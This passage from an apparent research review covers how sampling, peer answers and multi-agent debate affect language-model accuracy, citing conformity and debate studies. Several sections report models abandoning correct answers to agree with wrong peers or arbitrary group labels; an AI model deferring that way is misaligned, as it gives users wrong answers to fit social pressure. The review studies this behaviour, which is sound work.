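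### Noise and a model's error on the question

Numerical estimates let researchers measure how much of a model's error repeated sampling can remove. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models and measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 100,000 for a true value of 1,000 is off by two.

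They split each error into two parts:

$$\text{error of one answer}=\text{the model's mean error on the question}+\text{sampling noise}$$

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 1,000, but a model's estimates scatter around 100,000. Averaging more of those estimates reduces the random scatter, but the result gets closer to 100,000, which is 100 times too high.

For the typical model, 90.6 percent of the variance in its errors came from differences in its mean error from question to question, and only 9.4 percent was noise. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the mean error on each question, the remaining errors of answers from the same team were practically unrelated, so the draws were independent in that sense. But across questions their errors had a correlation of 0.906, because all answers to a question shared the same mean error. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to 30/(1 +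 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent ones.

Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by 1.7 percent for the median model and by 5.4 percent at most. If the models had been right on average on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent.

Making the answers more random didn't help. The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less predictable, from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models. The spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a ten-answer average changed by about 1 percent at most, because the extra spread was noise that averaging removed.

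Repeated sampling should help more when noise is a larger part of the error. Noise made up about a quarter of the variance on 15 questions about the number of objects in containers. Repeated sampling reduced one model's error on these questions by 21.7 percent, but the median model's by only 2.1 percent. A large share of noise may also explain PaLM's large gain in mathematics, since a mistake in one attempt may not recur in the next. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only small and medium-sized models with extended reasoning turned off, so the figures could be quite different for the strongest current models.

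Mixing models can remove some of the error that remains after sampling one model repeatedly, because different models don't have exactly the same mean error on a question. The correlation between the errors of two single answers was 0.591 when they came from different models and 0.906 when they came from the same model. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. The mixture was not clearly better than the team that used only the best of the five.

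Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried all 4,928 mixtures of two to five of the 15 models, and none significantly beat the most accurate model answering repeatedly. Among the five-model mixtures, the members' individual accuracy predicted the group's error almost perfectly (correlation 0.98), but the correlation between members' errors barely predicted it (−0.10).

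## What language models do when they see other models' answers

Models on a panel may also make the same mistakes because they have read one another's answers. In most experiments on this, researchers write the other answers themselves, so those answers are fixed and nobody reacts to the model's reply. In a feedback loop, by contrast, each model's answer becomes part of what later models see, so an early mistake can spread.

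### Scripted peers

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Eleven models answered alone and then again after seeing answers from six supposed peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five series abandoned, on average, 23.5 percent of the answers they had got right alone. When the peers had been right in earlier rounds, the average was 31.3 percent.

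Models abandoned even more of their right answers, 47.2 percent, when peers who had been wrong in earlier rounds gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues call this conformity too, but it looks more like distrust of a group with a bad record, because the models moved away from the answer their peers gave.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open models on MMLU (broad knowledge), GPQA (hard science) and SimpleQA (factual recall). The table shows how often a model switched from a right answer to its peers' wrong one.

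| What the model saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Wrong peers who say they are certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Wrong peers who give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Four wrong peers had about twice the effect of one on MMLU, and less than twice on the other tests. Giving extra peers less weight makes sense if their errors are correlated. A correct dissenter helped, but a dissenter with a different wrong answer made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from seeing the right answer rather than from the break in unanimity.

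On every test, at least 21 of the 23 models were less persuaded by peers who said they were certain than by peers who simply gave an answer. According to Hashemi and colleagues, the earlier paper *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found the opposite, that a confident tone made models conform more. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the effect of stated confidence may depend on either.

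Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, measured the probability a model gave to each possible answer and then showed it one peer's answer. The model changed its answer most often when it had given that answer a low probability. The peer's choice also mattered. The model changed its answer 48 percent of the time when the peer chose the answer it had rated second most likely, and 29 percent of the time when the peer chose the one it had rated least likely.

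Hussain and Nielbo found something similar when they separated the answers models kept after seeing one wrong peer answer from those they changed. On MMLU, models shown four wrong peer answers abandoned 14.7 percent of the first group and 73.4 percent of the second, which may have included many lucky guesses. Models also conformed much less in subjects where they were more accurate (correlation −0.92 across the 57 MMLU subjects).

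A model with little information should take others' answers into account, so changing its answer can be sound reasoning. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes an investment task in which the right response can be calculated. The model's private evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and so is each of up to three analysts. If three analysts who judged independently all contradict the model's evidence, they are right 84.5 percent of the time, and the model should switch. In most other conformity experiments, the model has no information about how accurate its peers are.

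### Repetition and labels

Some of what looks like deference to peers occurs even when no peers are mentioned. In Hu and Qu's *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), six small open models answered a question and then saw six lines stating the same wrong answer. When the lines named no speaker, the models abandoned 66.5 percent of their right answers, compared with 10.3 percent when the researchers only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4 percent, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 percent.

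Hu and Qu also found that repeating one answer could be more persuasive than having new speakers give it. This resembles the naive herding that Eyster and Rabin described, in which people count copied judgments as fresh evidence. If a system passes the same claim to a model through several channels, the model may treat it as several confirmations.

Labels that carry no evidence can also affect how often models adopt other models' answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models wrong answers from seven peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.4 percent when the prompt put model and peers in the same arbitrary colour group, and 4.2 percent when it put the peers in the other group. The colours were unrelated to who was right, so these changes can't be a reasonable response to the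 peers' reliability. The drop to 4.2 percent is an improvement only because the peers were always wrong.

Conformity rates in these experiments range from about 4 to 79 percent and depend largely on the question and the model. Model size does not consistently predict conformity. Larger models were more independent in BenchForm, but Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between size and conformity, and Hu and Qu found that larger Qwen models were more susceptible than smaller ones.

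Newer models have also replaced many of those in these experiments, including every model in BenchForm (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were among its strongest) and the six Hu and Qu used. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 generations. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times to establish which words it favoured. It then chose from four words, either alone or after invented participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

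With ten participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often when it was one they sometimes wrote themselves, 30 points more often when it was a near-synonym of their favourite that they never wrote, and no more often when it had a very different meaning. Most of the effect was present with five participants. For words the models sometimes wrote themselves, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

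The experiment shows that other answers can strongly influence these models when they find more than one option plausible. It doesn't show that the models give up right answers, because several words fitted each blank.

### Do wrong peers do more harm than right peers do good?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four open models 2,500 questions and the answers of six simulated peers. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and three gave different wrong ones. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6 to 62.9 percent. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose only from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

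The baseline explains much of this difference. In the mixed group, the right answer already leads by three votes to one. Six wrong peers change the evidence much more than six right peers do, because they reverse that lead instead of extending it.

Hu and Qu's experiment offers a fairer comparison because its baseline, a request to double-check, favours no answer. It used questions from the same pool and included the same four models. Compared with that baseline, models abandoned right answers 47.1 percentage points more often when six peers labelled as people were wrong, and corrected wrong answers 47.9 points more often when six peers were right. The effects were almost equal even though the wrong peers always gave the wrong answer that the model found most plausible.

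Hussain and Nielbo's models were easier to correct than to mislead. On MMLU, a unanimous group that was right corrected 59.6 percent of the models' wrong answers, while a unanimous group that was wrong overturned 25.1 percent of their right answers. On SimpleQA, the figures were 94.3 and 82.2 percent. So the claim in Qu and colleagues' title doesn't hold for language models in general.

Whether peers help overall also depends on who is right when the model and the group disagree. Let c be the share of a model's wrong answers that right peers correct, and h the share of its right answers that wrong peers overturn. If peers who agree with the model leave its answer alone, seeing them changes its accuracy by

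$$c\,P(\text{model wrong, peers right})-h\,P(\text{model right, peers wrong})$$

Given the MMLU figures, seeing its peers' answers helps a model unless the model is right in more than about 70 percent of the cases where either it or its peers are right, but not both. Whether a model gains or loses therefore depends on how accurate its peers are as well as how easily they sway it.

### Resisting wrong peers without ignoring right ones

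A prompt that tells a model to stand firm will reduce conformity in any experiment where the peers are always wrong, but it may also make the model reject correct answers. To test for this, Hussain and Nielbo tried six methods with both wrong and right peers. They measured resistance, the share of its right answers that a model kept, and receptivity, the share of its wrong answers that it corrected.

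The five methods that required an immediate answer all improved either resistance or receptivity but worsened the other. Weng and colleagues' Reflection method, which prompts a model to reconsider its answer, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo's own prompt, which asked the model to judge the question on its merits and favour neither side, raised resistance by 4.9 points but lowered receptivity by 10.7. A model that has only its own answer and the group's can't tell from the prompt which is right.

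Suppose a model and a group are equally accurate, so that of 100 questions only one of them gets right, each gets 50 right. With reflection, the model would keep about four right answers it would otherwise have abandoned, but it would also miss about eight corrections, so it would be less accurate overall. To break even, the model would have to be right on 66 of the 100. For the other four prompts that required an immediate answer, the break-even point is between 53 and 71. Such prompts make sense if the peers are clearly weaker than the model or if someone may have tampered with the peers, but they are likely to harm a panel of equally accurate models.

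The sixth method was to have the model work through the question before answering. On MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that mainly require recall, it had little effect on either. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it made models more resistant but less receptive, as the other methods did.

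A correct derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the group, which explains why reasoning can improve both qualities. The models rarely completed a correct derivation on GPQA, and there was nothing to derive on SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects only after seeing the pattern across the three tests, which makes the result less certain. But their written rule led someone who knew nothing about the study to classify 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

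In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning cut conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. But whenever the peers shared an answer, it was wrong, so the results can't settle whether reasoning helps overall or also makes models harder to correct.

### When models respond to one another

In Han, Tan and colleagues' *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of seven models judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In some groups, each model saw its neighbours' verdicts, stated confidence and reasons, and the process repeated for up to ten rounds. A formula then updated each model's verdict, giving adjustable weight to its neighbours.

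GPT-4o was right on 70 percent of the claims when it answered alone. With a setting that favoured a model's own verdict, groups in which each model saw two neighbours' answers reached 79 percent accuracy and took about five rounds to agree. When every model saw all the others' answers, accuracy was 85 percent and agreement took between three and four rounds. The standard errors were as high as nine points, so the accuracy gain from extra connections is uncertain. More connections also led to more wrong verdicts that were held with high confidence.

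The researchers' formula built in some of the influence, but not all of it. Even when the formula gave neighbours no weight, groups of GPT-4o models agreed after three to five rounds, presumably because each model could read its neighbours' reports.

Han and colleagues also tested groups in which a central model decided after reading six reports. The central model agreed more often with reports from copies of itself than with those from another model. Han and colleagues consider this a bias towards similar reasoning, but copies of a model would often agree even without seeing one another's answers. The group's accuracy depended more on the central model than on the others, as in the human networks with one influential person. All three models in the main experiments (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) are now out of date.

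A test with a few peers may not predict what happens in a large network. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) put 1,000 copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, in simulated social networks, where the copies decided whether to share political posts. A copy shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when two of its ten contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The researchers could use a single model's responses to predict how far posts would spread, but only when they measured those responses for different numbers of contacts.

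### Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues tested a longer feedback loop by repeating Music Lab, the experiment in which people chose songs after seeing how popular they were. They used 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each simulated listener was a copy of a model given an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It picked four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

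For each model, one independent world had 1,440 agents who saw no recommendation counts. Another 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who acted in turn and saw how often earlier agents in their world had recommended each song. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first. The experiment had 168,480 agents in total.

The researchers used two main measures. Divergence is how much the songs' shares of recommendations in a world with counts differ from their shares in the independent world. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run under the same conditions. When it is high, the same model choosing among the same songs can produce very different hits.

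Average divergence was about nine times as high as in the human data when titles were in random order, and four times as high when they were ordered by popularity. Models that reason before answering diverged less than the others. When titles were ordered by popularity, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared how well a song's success was predicted by its popularity in the independent world and by its popularity among the first 30 agents. The table gives the correlations for worlds that listed popular songs first. The "private choices" column compares songs' shares with their shares in the independent world, and the last column compares songs' popularity among the first 30 agents with their popularity among all later agents.

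| Population | Private choices | First 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the later ranking, and private choices hardly mattered. The reasoning models' hits, however, matched their private choices better than people's did, even though the models' average divergence was higher. This can happen because divergence also rises when a crowd exaggerates preferences it already has. For example, if two songs would get 60 and 40 percent of recommendations when agents choose privately, but 90 and 10 percent when agents see the counts, the shares change a lot but the same song stays ahead.

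Models that scored higher on a general capability index were less susceptible. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 with popularity ordering and −0.55 with random ordering, although the second figure was not quite statistically significant. Unpredictability also fell as capability rose.

People corrected early mistakes in almost every world of the original experiment, but the models did not do so reliably. Over time, popularity among the models moved closer to private preferences in some worlds and further away in others, and when songs were ordered by popularity, the average change was close to zero. As in the original, a song that nobody tried couldn't recover. Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four reduced divergence and unpredictability but didn't eliminate herding. Populations that matched their private choices from the start had less room to improve,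 and 720 agents may have been too few to show a slow correction.

The comparison with people is rough because Music Lab's visitors listened to real music, chose how many songs to try and decided what to download, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. No matched group of people did the models' version of the task, so the figures of nine and four times can't show how much of the difference comes from being a language model.

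Each population also consisted of copies of one model. The invented listeners had different tastes, but a mixture of models might have more varied private judgments and be better at breaking a cascade. Because choosing a song has no right answer, the experiment measured how far groups moved from their private choices, not how much accuracy they lost.

Newer models have replaced all 13, including the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If herding continues to decline as models become more capable, current models should herd less on this task. But the recent models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested still moved strongly towards other plausible answers, and nobody has yet tested those models in the same feedback loop.

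## Whether debate among models beats a vote

Some systems have models read each other's answers in the hope that this will correct more errors than it causes. In multi-agent debate, several instances of one or more models, called agents, first answer a question privately. In the next round, each agent reads the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, or once all the agents agree, the system takes a vote on their latest answers. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), Du's group found that debate helped most when the first answers were wrong in different ways.

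### Separating the discussion from the vote

Debate usually beats a single agent, but so does a vote without discussion. To find out what the discussion adds, we have to compare the final vote with a vote on the same agents' first, private answers. Suppose one agent is right 62 percent of the time, a vote on the private answers 72 percent, and a vote after the debate 70 percent. The debate beats the single agent by eight points, even though the discussion lowered the vote's accuracy by two points.

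A second comparison gives debate and voting the same computing power. Five agents that answer privately and then revise twice produce 15 answers, and they also have to read one another's. The same computing power could produce at least 15 private answers for a vote. Debate can therefore improve on the first answers and still be a poor use of computing power.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made the first comparison, using five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and human preferences. The table shows average accuracy.

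| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on private answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote beat every form of debate for both models, and longer debates usually did worse than short ones. For Qwen, the vote's lead over the best debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 percent of the time and the debate 76 percent. On the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2 percent. For Llama, the vote still leads when arithmetic is excluded, by 69.7 percent to 67.4 percent.

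Both models are small and old. Choi and colleagues also tried the larger Qwen2.5-32B on two of the benchmarks. The vote and the best debate scored almost the same on school mathematics (94.3 and 94.0 percent) and exactly the same on common sense. When they gave the small Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate scored higher than the vote on medical questions (84.2 versus 82.4 percent) but lower on mathematics (89.0 versus 93.7 percent).

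### Other models and equal budgets

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports tests of 23 small models in which three agents debated for three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks, but it had no advantage over a vote on nine private answers from the same model. In ten teams of different models, the first exchange raised accuracy from 84.6 to 87.2 percent, and further rounds added nothing.

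Somewhat stronger models gave similar results. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote of seven private answers with a two-round debate among three agents, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. On three mathematics benchmarks, the debate won one of the six comparisons, tied one and lost four. It used more than twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the vote in all six.

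Some of the apparent benefit of debate may come from having a second try. For all three models tested in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents that revised their own answers without seeing any others did at least as well as debating agents on a hard version of the MMLU knowledge test.

Reading other agents' messages also uses tokens that an agent could use for reasoning. Suppose an agent can handle 4,000 tokens in total, the question takes 200 and each message from another agent takes 500. An agent that answers privately has 3,800 tokens left for reasoning, compared with 1,800 in a debate among five agents and 300 in a debate among eight. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared debates and votes under such limits in 980 combinations of model, task, token limit and group size. The vote did at least as well in 93 percent of them, and debate was significantly better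 in only 0.5 percent. The gap nearly vanished when the limit was generous, which means that much of the vote's advantage came from the tight limits. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study by Wunderlich and colleagues that reached the opposite result when each agent had its own token allowance.

More capable models may gain less from working in groups. *PACE* (2026) summarises an evaluation of 260 systems of tool-using agents. In that evaluation, adding agents helped less as the agent working alone improved, and hurt performance once that agent succeeded about 45 percent of the time. Those systems did much more than debate, so the threshold may not apply to debate alone.

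The newest models rarely change their answers during debate, at least on matters of opinion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. Some groups consisted of GPT-5.6 models and others mixed GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8 and Inkling. In every type of group, the models ended with the option they started with in more than 92 percent of cases, even when instructed to challenge each other. If models change their answers as rarely on factual questions, a vote after the debate will seldom differ from a vote before it. But these questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether a good argument would have changed the models' answers.

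### Why belief in the right answer stays the same on average

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results of debate with a simple model. An agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. Every answer the agent reads adds one to the matching weight. If the right answer has weight a out of a total of A, and the agent reads n answers of which k are right, its belief in the right answer becomes

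$$p'=\frac{a+k}{A+n}$$

An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one has a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. If three are right, its belief stays at 6/10. If only two are right, it falls to 0.5, and if four are right, it rises to 0.7. When all five agents start with these weights, each answer is right with probability 0.6, so on average three of the five are right and the expected belief stays at 0.6. Individual debates move agents towards the truth or away from it, but the movements cancel on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The comparison of debate and voting in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* is consistent with this, since debate gained and lost many correct answers but came out only slightly ahead.

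Debate can make the vote less accurate without making the average agent less accurate. Before the debate, the five agents in the example err independently, and their majority is right 68.3 percent of the time. They then read the same five answers, and their beliefs move up or down together. Each agent is still right 60 percent of the time, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.05. Their five votes are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones, and the majority is right 66.7 percent of the time. Beliefs move further if the agents start with the same belief but hold it more weakly, with weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.17 after one round, and the five votes are equivalent to only three independent ones. If the agents end up in complete agreement, the vote is no more accurate than one agent.

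Something like this may have happened with Qwen in arithmetic. A single agent was right 81 percent of the time and a vote on private answers 99 percent, but after two rounds of debate the vote's accuracy fell to 76 percent.

The effect reverses on questions that most agents get wrong. If the agents' belief in the right answer is 0.4, their private vote is right 31.7 percent of the time, and one round of debate raises that to 33.3 percent. Agreement moves the vote's accuracy towards that of a single agent, which helps when the majority is usually wrong.

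### What the theorem assumes

The result holds only if an agent's peers are on average no better informed than the agent. Suppose the agent with weights of 3 and 2 reads five answers from peers who are right 80 percent of the time. On average four of the answers are right, so the agent's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If the peers are right 40 percent of the time, it falls to 0.5. Debate in a mixed group therefore shifts expected beliefs toward the group average, without changing that average. For example, if two agents each have a total weight of 5 and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, their expected beliefs after each reads both answers are 0.74 and 0.46, and the average is still 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for unequal agents in general.

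The model also ignores the reasoning behind each answer, so a careful proof and a lucky guess each add one to a weight. The theorem shows that a debate needs something that favours right answers over wrong ones, such as arguments that agents can recognise as good or bad. It can't show that arguments are useless, because real agents read each other's reasoning.

Choi and colleagues measured how much such an advantage could be worth by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. With this rule, Qwen's average rose to 82.9 percent after five rounds, well above the vote's 76.9. Nobody can use the rule in practice because it requires the answer key. As a substitute, the researchers had agents keep their answer when it matched the previous round's majority. These agents averaged 76.3 percent after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

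### An opposing theorem

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proved that debate can beat a vote on the agents' first answers. In their model, each response reflects some way of understanding the question, and one way is correct. Agents treat the responses as evidence about which understanding is correct and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The proof assumes that at least one agent starts from the correct understanding, that its response fits that understanding better than it fits any other, and that responses are independent of one another given the understanding.

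How far one right agent can lead the others in a debate depends on how much more likely its argument is under the correct understanding than under a mistaken one. Suppose two of three agents are wrong, and each of their arguments is twice as likely under the mistaken understanding as under the correct one. The third agent's argument is ten times as likely under the correct one. A reader who starts from even odds and reads all three arguments arrives at odds of 10 to 4 in favour of the correct understanding, or 71 percent, although the right answer would lose a vote by two to one. If the third agent's argument is only twice as likely under the correct understanding, the odds are 2 to 4 and the reader sides with the majority.

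The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Choi and colleagues assume that only the number of models giving an answer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, while Hu and colleagues assume that the reasoning distinguishes them and that at least one model has already reasoned its way to the right answer. Yoa and colleagues reconcile the theorems in much the same way, and conclude that systems should use debate only when Hu and colleagues' assumptions are likely to hold.

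The independence assumption is the weak point for panels of language models, because models that learned the same false claim provide only one piece of evidence when they agree on it. From the second round on, the agents have also read each other's responses, so their own can't be independent in the way the proof requires. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying and strong shared biases can violate the assumption.

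Their experiments, which compared seven agents' private vote with the result of up to ten rounds of debate, modestly favour debate. Most of the tasks involved judging answers. Debate won 15 of 22 comparisons, the vote won six and one was a tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the models, gained on all six datasets, by an average of 2.1 points. The largest change, however, was a loss for Llama 3.1-8B, which fell from 81.8 to 74.0 percent on a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the other differences were smaller than their standard errors. On one benchmark, the agents in most panels were either all correct or all wrong by the second round, so unanimity did not guarantee accuracy.

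### Diverse starts and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, made two changes to debate. To start with more diverse answers, they drew ten private answers and kept five that included as many different ones as possible. Separately, they trained agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take account of other agents' confidence. The table shows their average results over eight test sets, two of which are also part of a third.

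| Method, five agents | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on private answers | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Debate with a diverse start | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Debate with both | 75.1% | 70.6% |

With the diverse start, the chance that at least one of Qwen's five answers was right rose from 79 to 91 percent. But the method discards duplicates, and the most common answer is often the right one. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the five that remain include at most two right ones. Agents that only counted answers would do worse as a result, so the method relies on their ability to recognise the right one. The proof by Zhu and colleagues builds in this ability by assuming that debates with more distinct answers succeed at least as often as debates with fewer. In ordinary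 debates, the variety of first answers barely correlated with the gain from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

The balance in the constant-belief theorem no longer holds if agents give right answers with more confidence than wrong ones and weight the answers they read by that confidence. Suppose the agent with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one reads three right answers, each given with a confidence of 0.8, and two wrong ones, each given with 0.5. If it counts each answer in proportion to its confidence, the right answer's weight becomes 5.4 out of 8.4, so the agent's belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

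Neither comparison with the vote is quite fair. The diverse start used ten private answers, while the vote used five. The confidence training rewarded right answers as well as accurate confidence, so the trained agents may be better at the questions. Accurate confidence would also improve a vote, because a system can give more weight to confident private answers without any discussion. Zhu and colleagues compared their methods with a single model, a plain vote and ordinary debate, so it remains unclear how much the discussion contributed.

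### Training agents to criticise

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the model by Choi and colleagues so that an agent, after reading the answers, also adds weight based on its own criticism of them. Suppose the agent with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one reads three right answers and two wrong ones, then distributes five more units of weight. If it gives three of them to the right answer, its belief in that answer stays at 0.6. If its criticism is good enough that it gives four, its belief rises to 10/15, or 0.67.

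To train this ability, Liu and colleagues had a model solve mathematics problems several times, showed it two of its solutions, often with different answers, and rewarded it for then answering correctly. They tested debates among five copies of the model on four sets of mathematics problems, some from competitions. For Qwen3-8B trained this way, voting on the copies' private answers gave an average accuracy of 56.7 percent, and one round of debate raised it to 61.6 percent. For a version trained only to solve problems by itself, accuracy fell from 54.2 to 53.6 percent after debate.

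The 4.9-point gain is measured against the same trained agents' own first answers, so better starting answers can't explain it. This makes it stronger evidence for discussion than the results of Zhu and colleagues, although two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each. It is less clear that the debate was worth the computation it used. Liu and colleagues also had the trained model answer without discussion, 32 times per problem on three of the test sets and four times on the other. A vote on these answers averaged 65.0 percent across the four sets. On the first three sets, the vote used far more answers than the debate's ten, so a fair comparison for the same computation would need a vote on about ten answers.

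Liu and colleagues also explain why even agents that debate well should stop early. Each round of criticism changes their beliefs less than the last because the weights keep growing, and reading the same answers makes their errors more alike. On three of the four test sets, accuracy rose in the first rounds and then fell.

Yoa and colleagues saved computation by having models debate only when one seemed unsure. Their system lets one agent answer and consults another only if the first gave low probability to part of its answer or spread its probability widely. On one mathematics benchmark, answers with a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for those below 0.5. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored 87.2 percent on that benchmark, and a vote among seven answers scored 86.4 percent. The difference is four questions out of 500, but the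 system used about a fifth as many tokens.

### When one right agent can persuade the rest

Discussion helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose five agents each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a proof, and those who fail all give the same tempting wrong answer. A majority vote is right only 16 percent of the time. If an agent with a proof can always convince the others, the group is right whenever at least one agent finds it, which happens 83 percent of the time. Discussion should help in the same way when one agent finds a bug in a program and the others can confirm it by following the code.

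However, if a program can check the answers, the agents don't need to talk. A system can collect five private attempts, run the tests or the proof-checker on each, and keep one that passes. This also succeeds 83 percent of the time, and the attempts stay independent. *PACE* cites work by Ann and colleagues, who found that interaction was a disadvantage on automatically scored tasks when budgets were equal. Debate is more promising for arguments that models can check but programs can't, such as informal proofs, or when each agent has found part of a solution.

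Debate can also help when agents have different evidence. Qian describes experiments by Kenton and colleagues on a different kind of debate, in which models argue before a judge. Debate helped the judge when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed.

Even a checkable argument helps only if the readers check it properly. Qian points out that a discussion may settle on the most confident participant's answer even when it is wrong. If the agents share a blind spot, they may all accept the same flawed step, and any agent that objects will look mistaken. Forecasts of AI timelines offer even less to check, although one agent can still correct another's arithmetic or point out a source it missed.

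## Collecting and combining judgments so that less independence is lost

Organisers can prevent some of the damage from dependence when they collect answers, and correct some of the rest when they combine them. Collection comes first because the formulas used to combine answers can't recover a private judgment that nobody recorded.

### Private answers first

Organisers can have both independent answers and discussion if they collect private answers first, as Delphi and IDEA studies do. They should keep both the first and revised answers so they can compare them.

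The gap between the two answers measures influence. For someone who has seen the others' average, the weight they gave it is

$$\text{weight on others}=\frac{\text{revised answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{others' average}-\text{first answer}}$$

An expert who first said 2034, saw that the others averaged 2046 and moved to 2040 covered 6 of the 12 years between their answer and the average, so they gave the others a weight of 50 percent. The measure is unreliable for people whose first answer was already close to the average. Someone who moves from 2045 to 2047 after seeing the same average gets a weight of 200 percent.

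People may also revise because of news that arrived between the rounds. Organisers can separate the two effects by withholding the feedback from a random part of the panel. If the average forecast moved four years earlier among people who saw the feedback and one year earlier among those who didn't, the feedback accounts for three years. Organisers can't tell from this difference whether someone found new evidence or simply deferred, so it helps to ask people what changed their minds.

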